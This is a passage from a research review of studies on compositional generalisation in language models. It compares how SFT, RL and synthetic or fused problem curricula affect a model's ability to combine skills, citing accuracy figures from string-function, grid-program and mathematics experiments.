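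Supplying the idea raised accuracy by 18 to 30 points for all 12 models tested, so the models could do much of the remaining work once they knew what to exploit. But asking a model to state an idea first and then use it changed accuracy by less than 2 points for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 11.5 points.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether other hints would help as much as the reviewed ideas. They had GPT-5.4 write a step-by-step plan and a statement of the key idea from the problem alone. The plan added 3 to 10 points for the three models tested, and the statement of the key idea added 12 to 16. The reviewed ideas added 21 to 26, partly because they were drafted from the solutions.

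They conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck, since in 83.6% of all failures to solve a problem, the model had also failed the discovery test. That figure overstates the case, because models often solve problems despite failing the test. Qwen3.6-27B solved over half of the problems but passed the discovery test on only a quarter. In most such cases, the decisive idea appeared about a quarter of the way through its written reasoning. For three Qwen3.5 models, Xing and colleagues counted 294 failures in which discovery had also failed, and supplying the idea fixed exactly half of them. GPT-5.4, by contrast, stated the idea more often than it solved the problem.

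The failures that the idea fixed were also easier to fix by training. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3.5 models on 709 doctoral qualifying exam problems with written proofs. Training fixed 20.4% of those failures but only 6.8% of the ones that remained even with the idea. Some of these fixes may be luck, because a model that sometimes solves a problem can succeed on a second try without any training. After training, the models also failed some problems they could solve before, and the 9-billion-parameter model lost 6 points overall.

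In a method called ABSORB, a copy of the model that can see the key idea guides a copy that can't, word by word, with a limit on how far it can push the second copy away from its own choices. Average scores on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4 to 4.5 points, but discovery scores, which measure how well the models state the key idea in advance, barely changed.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, many problems stayed unsolved even when the model had every milestone and its answer. This seems to show the reverse, but a list of milestones is closer to a plan than to a key idea, and theirs left out the final step. They had also selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed in all eight attempts, although it could solve the milestones.

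Elsewhere their results agree with those of Xing and colleagues. Given the right list of milestones, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 38 AIME problems it had previously failed within eight attempts, compared with 5 when given a list from another problem. Adding the milestone answers brought no further gain (15).

This may explain why isolated training does so poorly on integrated problems. Exercises on separate blocks can improve execution, but each exercise shows which block to use. The steps are often stated in chained problems too, but not in integrated ones. This explanation is an inference, since Xing and colleagues didn't measure building blocks or sort their problems by kind of combination.

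### One model, one set of skills

No study in this report has trained one model on one set of skills and tested it on both chained and integrated problems of matched difficulty. He and colleagues came closest, with one model at three dependency levels, but they used insertions and deletions for the chains and segment trees for the branching tasks, so the skills changed along with the structure.

The made-up string functions of Yuan and colleagues could provide a cleaner test. Suppose a model has learned to delete vowels and to reverse a string. Applying each function once to "planet" is a chained problem with the answer "tnlp". Applying the pair 500 times is an integrated problem, because writing out a thousand steps is impractical. The solver has to notice that deleting vowels only matters the first time and that an even number of reversals cancels out, which gives "plnt". Both problems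 use the same two functions, and the model can't have seen either function under its invented name before the experiment.

One way to match the difficulty is to train a separate copy of the model directly on each kind of problem, and lengthen the chains until both copies score the same on new problems. This would also show whether the model can learn the integrated problems, which *OMEGA* left open. Other copies would then train on only the single functions or only the chains, and be tested on both kinds of problem.

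If the kind of combination decides whether transfer happens, training on single functions should help much more with the chains than with the integrated problems. If combining is a general skill, training on chains should help with both. Repeating the integrated test with the shortcut given in the prompt would show whether the remaining failures happen because the model doesn't find the shortcut or because it can't use it.

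## Which stage of training teaches a model to combine?

The studies also differ in the stage of training at which a model practises combining. A model could learn this in pretraining, SFT or RL, and researchers disagree mostly about RL. Some think RL can teach a model to combine parts that it has only learned separately. Others think RL only makes a model more reliable at combinations it already learned in pretraining or SFT.

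Both sides usually rely on pass@k. In some studies, the original model catches up with the RL-trained one when both get several hundred attempts per problem, which suggests that RL only made rare successes common. In others, the original model still trails. Qu argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on what the model could do beforehand.

### Programs with no shorter version

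Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, make the strongest case for SFT. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, to write short programs in a language with 119 operations on grids of numbers, such as rotating or recolouring. Given grids before and after a change, the model has to write a program that makes the change. The score is pass@64, and a program counts as correct only if it works on all the held-out grids. Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero.

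Some two-step programs give the same result as a single operation. For example, flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand call such a program reducible. Rotating and recolouring a grid is irreducible, because no single operation does both.

The example grids can also make a two-step problem look like a one-step problem. If a program flips and recolours a grid, but every grid in the prompt is symmetrical, recolouring alone explains the examples. Ma and Anand therefore chose grids that ruled out shorter programs. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B solved two-step problems after SFT on each kind of data.

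| Two-step programs in the SFT data | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

They conclude that the model needs both irreducible programs and carefully chosen grids. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, since 6.9% is well above the roughly 1% they treat as noise.

More training data did not make up for shortcuts in the examples. Training on random two-step programs, or on almost twice as many one-step examples, gave scores of at most 2.2%. With irreducible examples, which have no shortcut, the score rose steadily from 0% to 33.6% as the number of examples grew from 0 to 250. The solutions covered 139 different pairs of operations, so the model had not just memorised a few. Examples with shortcuts probably failed because they don't show the model when a second operation is needed.

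Ma and Anand also say that shortcut examples "actively" destroy what the good ones teach. They kept the total at 100 examples and replaced some irreducible programs with reducible ones, which have shortcuts. The score was 14.7% when 16% of the examples had shortcuts and 3.6% when 77% did. But the score was roughly proportional to the number of good examples left, at about 0.16 to 0.23 points per good example, so the shortcut examples may have lowered it only by replacing good ones.

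RL added little. When SFT had covered only single operations, RL produced no two-step solutions. When SFT had included two-step programs, RL raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, and the gain disappeared at 256 attempts or more. RL helped the model solve more two-step problems and find more varied solutions, but scores on three-step and four-step problems stayed flat. Adding three-step programs to the SFT data did help:

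| Test problems | No three-step examples in SFT | 250 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three-step | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four-step | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Ma and Anand infer that a model needs examples at each depth it is supposed to reach. But longer programs are also much harder to find. The 119 operations make 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, although many don't fit together, so a model that can combine operations may still fail to guess the right three.

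In the grid problems, the model has to work out which operations to use. The string problems of Yuan and colleagues name the functions and give their order, so the model only has to carry them out.

### How big a step RL has to take

*Select and Improve* reports a similar limit on RL in a task where the prompt states every operation. The problems use arithmetic that wraps around after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1, and arbitrary symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number.

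In one experiment, SFT taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to work either forwards from the start or backwards from the end, regardless of which suited the problem. RL on longer problems then taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. Copies that had learned only one method never discovered the other, and after RL they scored 58% (forwards only) and 51% (backwards only).

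The researchers then joined several such problems into a chain. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on data that included some two-part chains, and another on single problems only. They then trained both copies with RL on chains of three to five parts. The first copy improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the individual parts.

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model first learned functions one at a time and then learned to combine them through RL. The most plausible explanation is that their RL began with pairs, some of which the model could already solve, while *Select and Improve* went straight from single problems to chains of three or more.

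The length of the first chains can make a large difference. *Select and Improve* gave the model eight attempts at each problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at pairs would solve 83% of the problems at least once, but a model that succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts at longer chains would solve only 0.8%. Yuan and colleagues also used a larger model (8 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion) and far more RL problems (50,000, against 1,024), so rare successes would have had more chances to occur.

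Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Compositional Self-Improvement* because they used the same kind of string functions as Yuan. They trained a small model on one or two functions at a time and then tried RL on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, even with twice the usual budget, so it never received a reward. After a short round of SFT on five-step chains, the model improved steadily with RL on the same problems.

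| Study | Combined examples before RL | Problems in RL | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | Solved 64% of new pairs |
| *Select and Improve* | None | Three to five parts | No improvement |
| *Select and Improve* | Two-part chains | Three to five parts | Large improvement |
| Shin and colleagues | One- and two-step chains | Five steps | Never received a reward |
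| Shin and colleagues | The same, then some five-step chains | Five steps | Steady improvement |

The table suggests that combined examples in SFT are not always necessary or sufficient. The outcome depends on whether the model sometimes succeeds on the problems used for RL. Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B on Python programs that join three functions, where the model sometimes succeeded without help. There the extra SFT mainly reduced the budget needed, as RL reached 55.6% after it and 54.3% without it on twice the budget.

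### Predicting whether RL will work

Qu tested this idea on three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit (dropping any carry). Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both kinds.

All three models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave some copies 100 or 300 combined examples before RL. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new combined problems before and after RL.

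| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

In some of these cases, the model learned mostly during SFT. With 300 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved three-quarters of the problems before RL began.

Qu also trained copies on only one of the operations, with and without combined examples, for 18 starting points in all. Before RL, nine of these solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts, and all nine improved with RL. Eight of the other nine stayed at zero. The exception was the Gemma model that had seen no combined examples, which reached 48% accuracy on new problems. Before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 tries each, possibly as few as six successes in 128,000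 attempts.

The Gemma result suggests that the dispute is partly about wording. RL strengthened something the model already had, but the model's initial success rate was so low that for practical purposes it could not do the task.

A model's score on the separate parts predicted its results after RL less well than its complete solutions did. Copies trained on only the first operation, plus 300 combined examples, almost always failed when Qu tested the second operation alone. Yet after RL, they solved 17–40% of the combined problems, which need both operations. They had apparently learned the second operation only as part of a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the parts gives better predictions than complete solutions do.

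### Teaching the parts before RL

Cheng and colleagues argue that SFT on the parts, followed by RL on combinations, works better than SFT on combinations. Their questions about invented people combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. The hardest test uses a relation, such as "adviser of", that appeared in none of the training questions. These are their results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training | Chains of relations seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
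|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the parts | 14.9% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| SFT on combined questions | 51.3% | 41.0% | 10.5% |
| SFT on combined questions, then RL | 83.8% | 71.5% | 17.1% |
| SFT on the parts, then RL | 74.9% | 58.8% | 36.9% |

The model that scored 36.9% had RL, and the one that scored 10.5% didn't. The first model's lead on unfamiliar relations was only about 20 points over the copy that had RL after SFT on combined questions, and that copy did better on the two easier tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar advantage on unfamiliar relations (50.5% against 33.1%), with little difference on the other tests. The advantage held across three training runs.

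This supports the idea that models can learn to combine during RL, but it doesn't show that training on the parts alone is enough, because the RL used combined questions. RL on the separate parts barely changed the scores on combined questions. The parts were also less isolated than in Qu's experiment, since each already involved chains of two to five facts. The Qwen model could answer roughly a quarter to a third of the combined questions before RL, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from.

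Cheng and colleagues tried SFT on a mixture of parts and combined questions, without any RL. The model trained this way scored 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, compared with 50.9% for parts followed by RL, but it did slightly better on the easier tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the separate parts in the training data. Training another copy with mixed SFT followed by RL would help show how much RL adds.

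Their pass@k results favour RL more. After SFT on the parts, the model with RL stayed well ahead of the one without it, even at 512 attempts. After SFT on combined questions, the gap had almost closed by 32 attempts.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reaches a different conclusion about what SFT should contain. In its string tasks, SFT on two-step and three-step problems prepared a model for new problems better than SFT on single functions. This result and Cheng's conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng's "parts" were already chains. RL then worked best on combinations that SFT had not covered. The model gained least on unseen combinations when SFT and RL used the same ones.

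RL could not fully make up for functions missing from SFT. When SFT covered every function, RL raised accuracy on unseen three-step problems from 22% to 55%. When SFT left out four functions, accuracy rose only from 15% to 36%, although the RL problems included them.

### A model with known pretraining

All of these experiments, except the one with Shin and colleagues' small string model, start from models already trained on vast amounts of text, which could have taught them something about combining. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who first presented their work as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoided this by pretraining a small model from scratch on strings of letters. Simple rules replace one letter with several or several with one, and the pretraining data consisted of long sequences of these replacements, applied one at a time.

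In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", for example, the ordinary way to reduce "bae" is to write "bc" and then "a". A shorter solution combines the two steps and goes straight from "bae" to "a".

Before RL, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During RL, it first got better at the individual rules, then began to merge them, and later reused merged steps it had found.

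This is good evidence that RL can produce solutions that the original model practically never writes. But the token limit makes the contrast sharper, because a model that knew every rule and applied them one at a time would still run out of tokens. The experiment mainly tests whether a model can learn to merge steps, which is a different skill from carrying a result from one step to the next.

Merging also depended on pretraining. RL rarely led to merged steps if the model had seen few reductions in a row during pretraining. Seeing more reductions overall did not help when they were scattered among other steps. The model apparently needed to have seen the steps one after another before RL could teach it to merge them, much as the model in *Select and Improve* needed to have seen short chains.

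Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain why imitation did worse than RL, a result Yuan and colleagues had found too. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 succeed. An invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Imitation trains the model to copy the successful attempts whole, including the invalid step. RL compares successes with failures, and because the step appears in 50% of successes but 75% of failures, RL makes it less common. In the experiment, imitation led to many more invalid shortcuts than RL did.

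They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. SFT taught the model to remove one component at a time, and it solved 39 of 40 problems that could be finished this way within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 longer problems within 16 attempts, always by merging steps correctly. It also learned a simplification it had never needed in training and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases. The components had invented names, but once SFT taught the model what they did, it may have used logic it learned in pretraining.

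### Combined examples that a model makes for itself

If RL needs a few successes to get started, SFT can supply them by training the model on combined examples built from its own answers. In the method of Shin and colleagues, the model solves each part separately, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model trains on the result as if it were a correct solution. This method produced the five-step chains that got RL started in their string experiment, and only 77% of those chains were right.

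The method also worked without RL. Qwen3.5-2B learned 119 commands for processing text, then trained on its own combinations of two, three and four commands. On new problems with two to six commands, it averaged 88% when all the commands had appeared in combined training examples, 73% when one had appeared only by itself, and 46% when all of them had appeared only by themselves. The last condition is the closest to Yuan's test, where imitation reached only 15%, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

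One predictable way self-made examples fail is that the model gets the parts wrong. In a task of finding routes through connected rooms, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms went on to average 81% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19%.

The rule for joining the answers can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, the model might add 11 and 22 to get 33, then 60 and 45 to get 105. Writing these side by side gives 33105, but the right answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 has to be carried. When Shin and colleagues removed such cases from training, the model kept improving. It even learned to do sums that needed this kind of carry, probably because it had practised carrying within the smaller sums.

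Removing bad examples doesn't always work so well. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four because it only compares the runs within each half. Leaving out such cases removed the errors but left the model with no examples of runs that grew when strings were joined. The model did badly on those cases, however accurate the remaining examples were.

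Shin and colleagues give a simple limit for the share of wrong examples. If ε is the chance that the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ is the chance that the joining rule fails even when all the parts are right, then

share of wrong examples ≤ ε + ξ

For five parts with a 5% error rate each, ε is at most 25%. If the rule is always valid, at least 75% of the examples will be right. The method gives better examples than asking the model to solve whole problems whenever ε + ξ is lower than the model's error rate on them. That is most likely when the model knows the parts well but rarely combines them successfully.

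### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies varies the training data at every stage. He and colleagues compared separate and combined tasks only in RL. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* varied the data in both SFT and RL, but started from a model whose pretraining data is not public. Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled pretraining but did not compare separate and combined problems at each later stage.

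A fully crossed experiment would compare eight versions of a model, varying whether pretraining, SFT and RL each include only separate parts or also their combinations. Researchers would train every version from scratch on invented operations, with the same amount of training at each stage, and measure pass@k after every stage. The tests would include new pairs, longer chains and operations that the model had never practised in combination.

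The most informative version of the model would see combinations only in RL. If RL can teach combining, this model should eventually solve new combinations about as well as one that saw combinations earlier in training. If it improves only on combinations it could already solve within a few hundred attempts before RL, then RL is mostly strengthening existing abilities. RL would have to begin with combinations of two building blocks, and the researchers would need to record how often the model succeeded at the start. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the model failed to learn despite receiving rewards or never received any.

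The experiment should also compare problems that name the operations, as Yuan's do, with problems that use the same operations but show only inputs and outputs, as Ma and Anand's do. This would show whether RL fails to extend the grid programs because they require deeper combinations or because the model has to find the operations itself.

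## Do synthetic curricula and mixed-domain problems raise scores on unseen mathematics?

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented functions and puzzles, but developers usually want a model that does better on ordinary mathematics it hasn't seen. Many train it on a synthetic curriculum, a set of generated problems that often progresses from parts to combinations or from easy to hard.

Several of these curricula have raised scores on standard tests, but it is harder to tell why. The models may have become better at combining skills, or they may have gained from more problems, better-written solutions or practice on problems like those in the test.

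### From factorials to a fused problem

Suppose we want to prepare a model to find the smallest group of two or more people in which the number of possible pairs is a multiple of 1,000. This problem combines combinatorics (counting arrangements) with number theory (the study of whole numbers). A group of n people has C(n,2) = n(n−1)/2 pairs, so n(n−1) must be a multiple of 2,000, which is 16 × 125. Consecutive numbers share no factor greater than 1, so one of them must be a multiple of 125 and one must be a multiple of 16. The first consecutive numbers that fit are 624 (39 × 16) and 625 (5 × 125), so the answer is 625 people, who make 195,000 pairs. Trying each group size in turn, starting from two, would take 624 attempts.

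A curriculum designer works backwards from that solution to the helper concepts. Factorials lead to combinations, and prime factorisation leads to the fact about consecutive numbers. A short program can generate as many drills as needed on factorials and combinations, such as 7! = 5,040 or C(10,3) = 120, with exact answers. Fused problems are harder to generate with a program, so researchers usually ask a strong language model to write them, then check the answers.

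The designer next fuses pairs of topics. One fused problem might ask for the GCD of 60 and the number of ways to choose 4 people out of 12. This problem is chained because the solver computes 495 and then finds the GCD, 15. The question about pairs of people is integrated. The designer also has to choose an order for the problems, perhaps factorials, then combinations, then fused problems.

The last step is to hold out a combination of domains for testing. The training set could include problems that combine combinatorics with algebra, and algebra with number theory, but none that combine combinatorics with number theory. None of the mathematics curricula below includes this step.

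No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on named helper concepts, such as factorials and combinations, and then tested it on problems that use them together. The algebra drills of Gorceix and colleagues come closest in method. *Learning to Solve Complex Problems via Dataset Decomposition* (Zhao, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in content. It starts from whole problems and extracts the parts.

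DECOMP uses GPT-4o to split a worked solution into steps, label each step with a concept and write a new question about it. GPT-4o then solves each new question twice, once with the original problem in view and once without, and DECOMP keeps the question only if the answers agree. The new solutions can be split again in the same way. For example, DECOMP turned the problem of writing (3⁴ + 3²) / (3³ − 3) in lowest terms into separate questions about the value of 3³, the GCD of 30 and 8, and the simplification of (3³ + 3) / (3² − 1).

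Zhao and colleagues expanded 360 problems from MATH into 4,500 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. The model scored 50.8% on 500 MATH test problems, compared with 48.4% when trained on the 360 originals and 49.6% when trained on the originals with new solutions written by GPT-4o. The error on each score is about 2.2 points, so the parts extracted from the original problems may have added a point or two, or nothing. The training set also kept the original problems, so the model practised whole problems as well as parts.

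The other mathematics test of DECOMP was even smaller. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and tested on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. It scored 13.3% with DECOMP, one problem more than the 10.0% it scored with no training. After ordinary SFT on the 30 original problems, it scored 3.3%.

### Fusing pairs of problems

The best-known attempt to train on fused mathematics problems is *MathFusion* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It matched each of about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH with the most similar other problem, as measured by a text-embedding model. GPT-4o-mini then fused each pair in three ways.

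One of the pairs involves a boat that makes 4 trips a day with 12 people per trip, and four buses with different numbers of passengers. The boat carries 96 people in two days, and the buses carry 75 if the first one holds 12.

- Sequential fusion puts the boat's 96 people on the first bus and asks for the new total on the buses, which is 579.
- Parallel fusion merges the two stories and asks how many people the boat and the buses carry altogether.
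- Conditional fusion asks which of the two carries more people.

Fusion can also produce ambiguous problems. The parallel version asks for the total over two days without saying whether the buses run on both days, so the answer could be 123 or 198. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that some generated problems contain errors or ambiguities.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the solutions. The three kinds of fusion added 45,000 problems to the original 15,000, and the researchers fine-tuned three models on all 60,000. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH and four collections that supplied no training problems: CollegeMath, DeepMind-Mathematics, OlympiadBench and TheoremQA. They report an average gain of 18.0 points over training on the original problems alone.

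That baseline had a quarter of the data. The table shows average scores on the six tests and adds DART-Math, a dataset that mostly supplies more solutions to hard existing problems, without fusing any.

| Model | Original problems (15,000) | DART-Math (60,000) | MathFusion (60,000) | DART-Math (590,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 27.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.0% | 32.9% | 36.1% | 38.8% |
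| Llama3-8B | 22.2% | 37.6% | 39.0% | 39.7% |

With equal amounts of data, MathFusion's lead shrinks from 17 to 20 points to between 0.1 and 3.2. Adding more solutions to existing problems therefore gave most of the benefit without any new combinations. For Mistral and Llama, MathFusion's lead was largest on MATH (7.5 and 6.9 points), which had supplied many of the source problems. On TheoremQA, DART-Math was ahead with all three models, sometimes only slightly.

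Better-written solutions probably explain part of the gain too. Pei and colleagues found that a mathematics model could predict the fused solutions much more easily than the original ones, and they suggest that generated solutions are easier to learn from. Their main comparison lacks a useful control, which would be the original 15,000 problems with new solutions by GPT-4o-mini.

Their data allows one fairly clean test of whether combining problems helps, because each kind of fusion had the same number of problems and the same solution writer. Models trained on sequential or parallel fusion scored 3 to 4 points higher than models trained on conditional fusion, which only requires solving two separate problems and comparing the results. This suggests that linking problems helps, but conditional problems often end in an answer like "the boat", so they may also be poorer practice for tests that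 mostly ask for numbers or formulas.

In *MathMixup*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to control the difficulty of fused problems. They paired similar problems of different difficulty. From each pair, GPT-4o wrote a "hybrid" problem meant to be harder than both and a "decomposed" one meant to fall between them in difficulty. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, solved the new problems with the two originals and their answers as hints.

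They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of MathFusion-style data, which they generated with their own procedure. Across seven tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2025, their models' average scores were 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than the copies'. This comparison is fairer than the 18-point one because the amount of training data was equal, and the gain is correspondingly small.

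The gain may not come from better combinations, because both of the paper's showcase problems are flawed. In the hybrid problem, buoys sit at equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, and the solver must count the arrangements in which 0, z and z³ form an equilateral triangle for every buoy z. The answer is 0, because one buoy always sits at z = 1, where z and z³ are the same point. Yet Li and colleagues rate this problem harder than both of its sources. In the decomposed problem, the solver must count the sets of four points on the circle that add up to zero without being equally spaced. There are infinitely many, because any two pairs of opposite points add up to zero.

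Two examples don't show how common such flaws are among the 23,000 new problems. GPT-4o screened all of them, and people checked a random tenth. A flawed problem can still give a model useful practice in writing algebra, but a curriculum that depends on precise difficulty levels needs better problems.

### Joining solved problems for RL

Supervised training uses both problems and their solutions, so a gain in scores could come from either. *Composition-RL* avoids this by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a correct final answer. It joins problems whose answers are already known. In one example, the answer to the first question is 7, which the new prompt calls X. The second question contains the number 1, which the prompt replaces with Y, defined as 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first question to find Y, and the correct final answer is still the known answer to the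 second question.

A model learns nothing in RL from problems it solves on every attempt, and joining problems was meant to put these to use. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the 12,000 problems in the MATH training set, the share it solved on every attempt passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at about 75%, which left roughly 3,000 useful problems. Joining problems makes them harder, and for one 1.5-billion-parameter model it reduced the share solved on every attempt from 81.5% to 41.4%.

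The researchers trained four models on single problems and on joined ones, with the same number of updates. The table shows the average score on six tests, four in mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and IMOBench) and two in science and general knowledge (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

| Model | Single problems (12,000) | Joined problems (12,000) | Joined problems (199,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
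| Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

Training on only 12,000 joined problems helped every model, and using 16 times as many added at most about a point, so extra data explains little of the gain. The largest gain, 11 points for the 30-billion-parameter model, is also the least reliable. After training on single problems, that model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, so part of its gain may be recovery from a poor baseline run.

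Difficulty could still explain the gain, as it could for the string functions of Yuan and colleagues. The researchers ran three further experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model that narrow the possible explanations. Training on the same pairs of problems in one prompt without a link lowered the score to 24.8%, below training on single problems. Keeping the link but also supplying the first answer gave 28.0%, no better than single problems. The third experiment used only 7,200 problems that a partly trained model already solved on every attempt. Training on these problems joined together raised the model's average score by 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for training on them one at a time, with up to 32 attempts each.

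The gain therefore seems to depend on having to work out a result and use it. This is some of the best evidence from ordinary mathematics for compound training, since in the third experiment the model could learn nothing more from the parts alone. The experiments did not compare the joined problems with single problems that are equally hard.

The same paper tried MathFusion's problems in RL, with 12,000 examples, and got 22.8%, more than 5 points below the baseline. Wrong answers in the training data are a likely cause, though the paper doesn't isolate it. A wrong answer spoils one example in SFT, but in RL it can reward a mistake and penalise correct reasoning. This is much less of a risk for problems made by combining ones with known answers.

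### Mixing subjects

Joining problems also works across subjects. In one experiment, the first question in each joined problem came from a physics collection and the second from MATH. The table compares Qwen3-4B-Base trained on these problems with copies trained on the two subjects separately. The bottom row shows the copy from the earlier experiment, which was trained on 199,000 joined mathematics problems.

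| Training data | Four mathematics tests | GPQA and MMLU-Pro | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 16.6% | 51.2% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed | 14.1% | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics, then physics | 17.7% | 53.3% | 29.5% |
| Physics joined to mathematics | 21.6% | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics joined to mathematics | 20.2% | 53.9% | 31.4% |

Training on problems that joined mathematics with physics scored 5.8 points higher overall than training on a mixture of separate problems from the two subjects. It also beat training on mathematics alone by 4.5 points, but joining mathematics problems to each other gained 3.3 points, so crossing subjects seems to have added about one point. The joined set also had 141,000 problems, while the mixture had 12,000 mathematics problems plus the physics collection. In a smaller test with 10,000 problems from several sciences, joining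 scored 25.7% and mixing 23.0%.

The physics and the mathematics are also barely connected. The physics question produces a number, and an arbitrary statement such as "Y is 6 less than X" carries it into the mathematics question. Neither question requires a method from the other subject. Because these problems only chain separate questions, the result doesn't conflict with *OMEGA*, where models hardly improved on integrated problems after training on the separate skills.

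Simply mixing domains gave uneven results in another study, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which trained a model with RL on different combinations of mathematics, puzzles and code. Adding puzzles to mathematics raised the average on three mathematics tests from 47.5% to 49.7%, but the gain came from one test that rose by 12.6 points while another fell by 6.7. The code average dropped from 64.2% to 44.9%. Adding code to mathematics left the mathematics average almost unchanged at 47.2%.

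Training on the subject being tested also doesn't always help most. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) found that training on algebra raised scores on easy geometry problems by 13.6 points, while training on geometry raised them by 6.1. At the next level of difficulty, the gains were 4.2 and 2.4 points. Some other pairs of fields interfered with each other. The gains from algebra fit Goudarzi and colleagues' finding that a shared method matters more than a shared topic, since many geometry problems end with an equation to solve.

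Two studies outside mathematics suggest that a few combined examples can raise scores substantially. In one, *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 single-skill instructions and then added 500 that each combined two skills. The score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions graded by GPT-4o, rose from −22.8 to 23.9. They chose which skills to combine by mapping how often skills occur together in real data. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, their full method scored 23.0 and randomly chosen pairs scored 19.7, so most of the gain didn't depend on the map. On the mathematics and data part of the test, however, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B fell from 22.4 to 18.9 after the training.

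The other study, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026), used RL to train models on program-generated questions about fictional people, such as who is the nephew of the friend of a certain birdwatcher. The models improved on real question-answering benchmarks, and their written reasoning contained more correct intermediate answers. The fictional facts were useless on those benchmarks, so the models must have learned something more general, most likely how to follow a chain of facts.

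### Does the order matter?

The most systematic test of starting with easy problems found no benefit, although the approach seems natural because people learn that way and RL needs some early successes. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters with SFT and with RL on three kinds of generated problem: word problems with a chain of arithmetic steps, problems that ask for a total made of many parts, and knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth.

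The models were trained on the easier levels and tested on harder ones. Some copies were trained on the problems in shuffled order, others from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in bands of mixed difficulty. Every copy received the same number of updates. The table shows some of the RL results on the hardest tests.

| Model | Test | Before RL | Shuffled | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
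| Llama3.2-3B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Totals of 16 to 19 parts | 0% | 53% | 52% |
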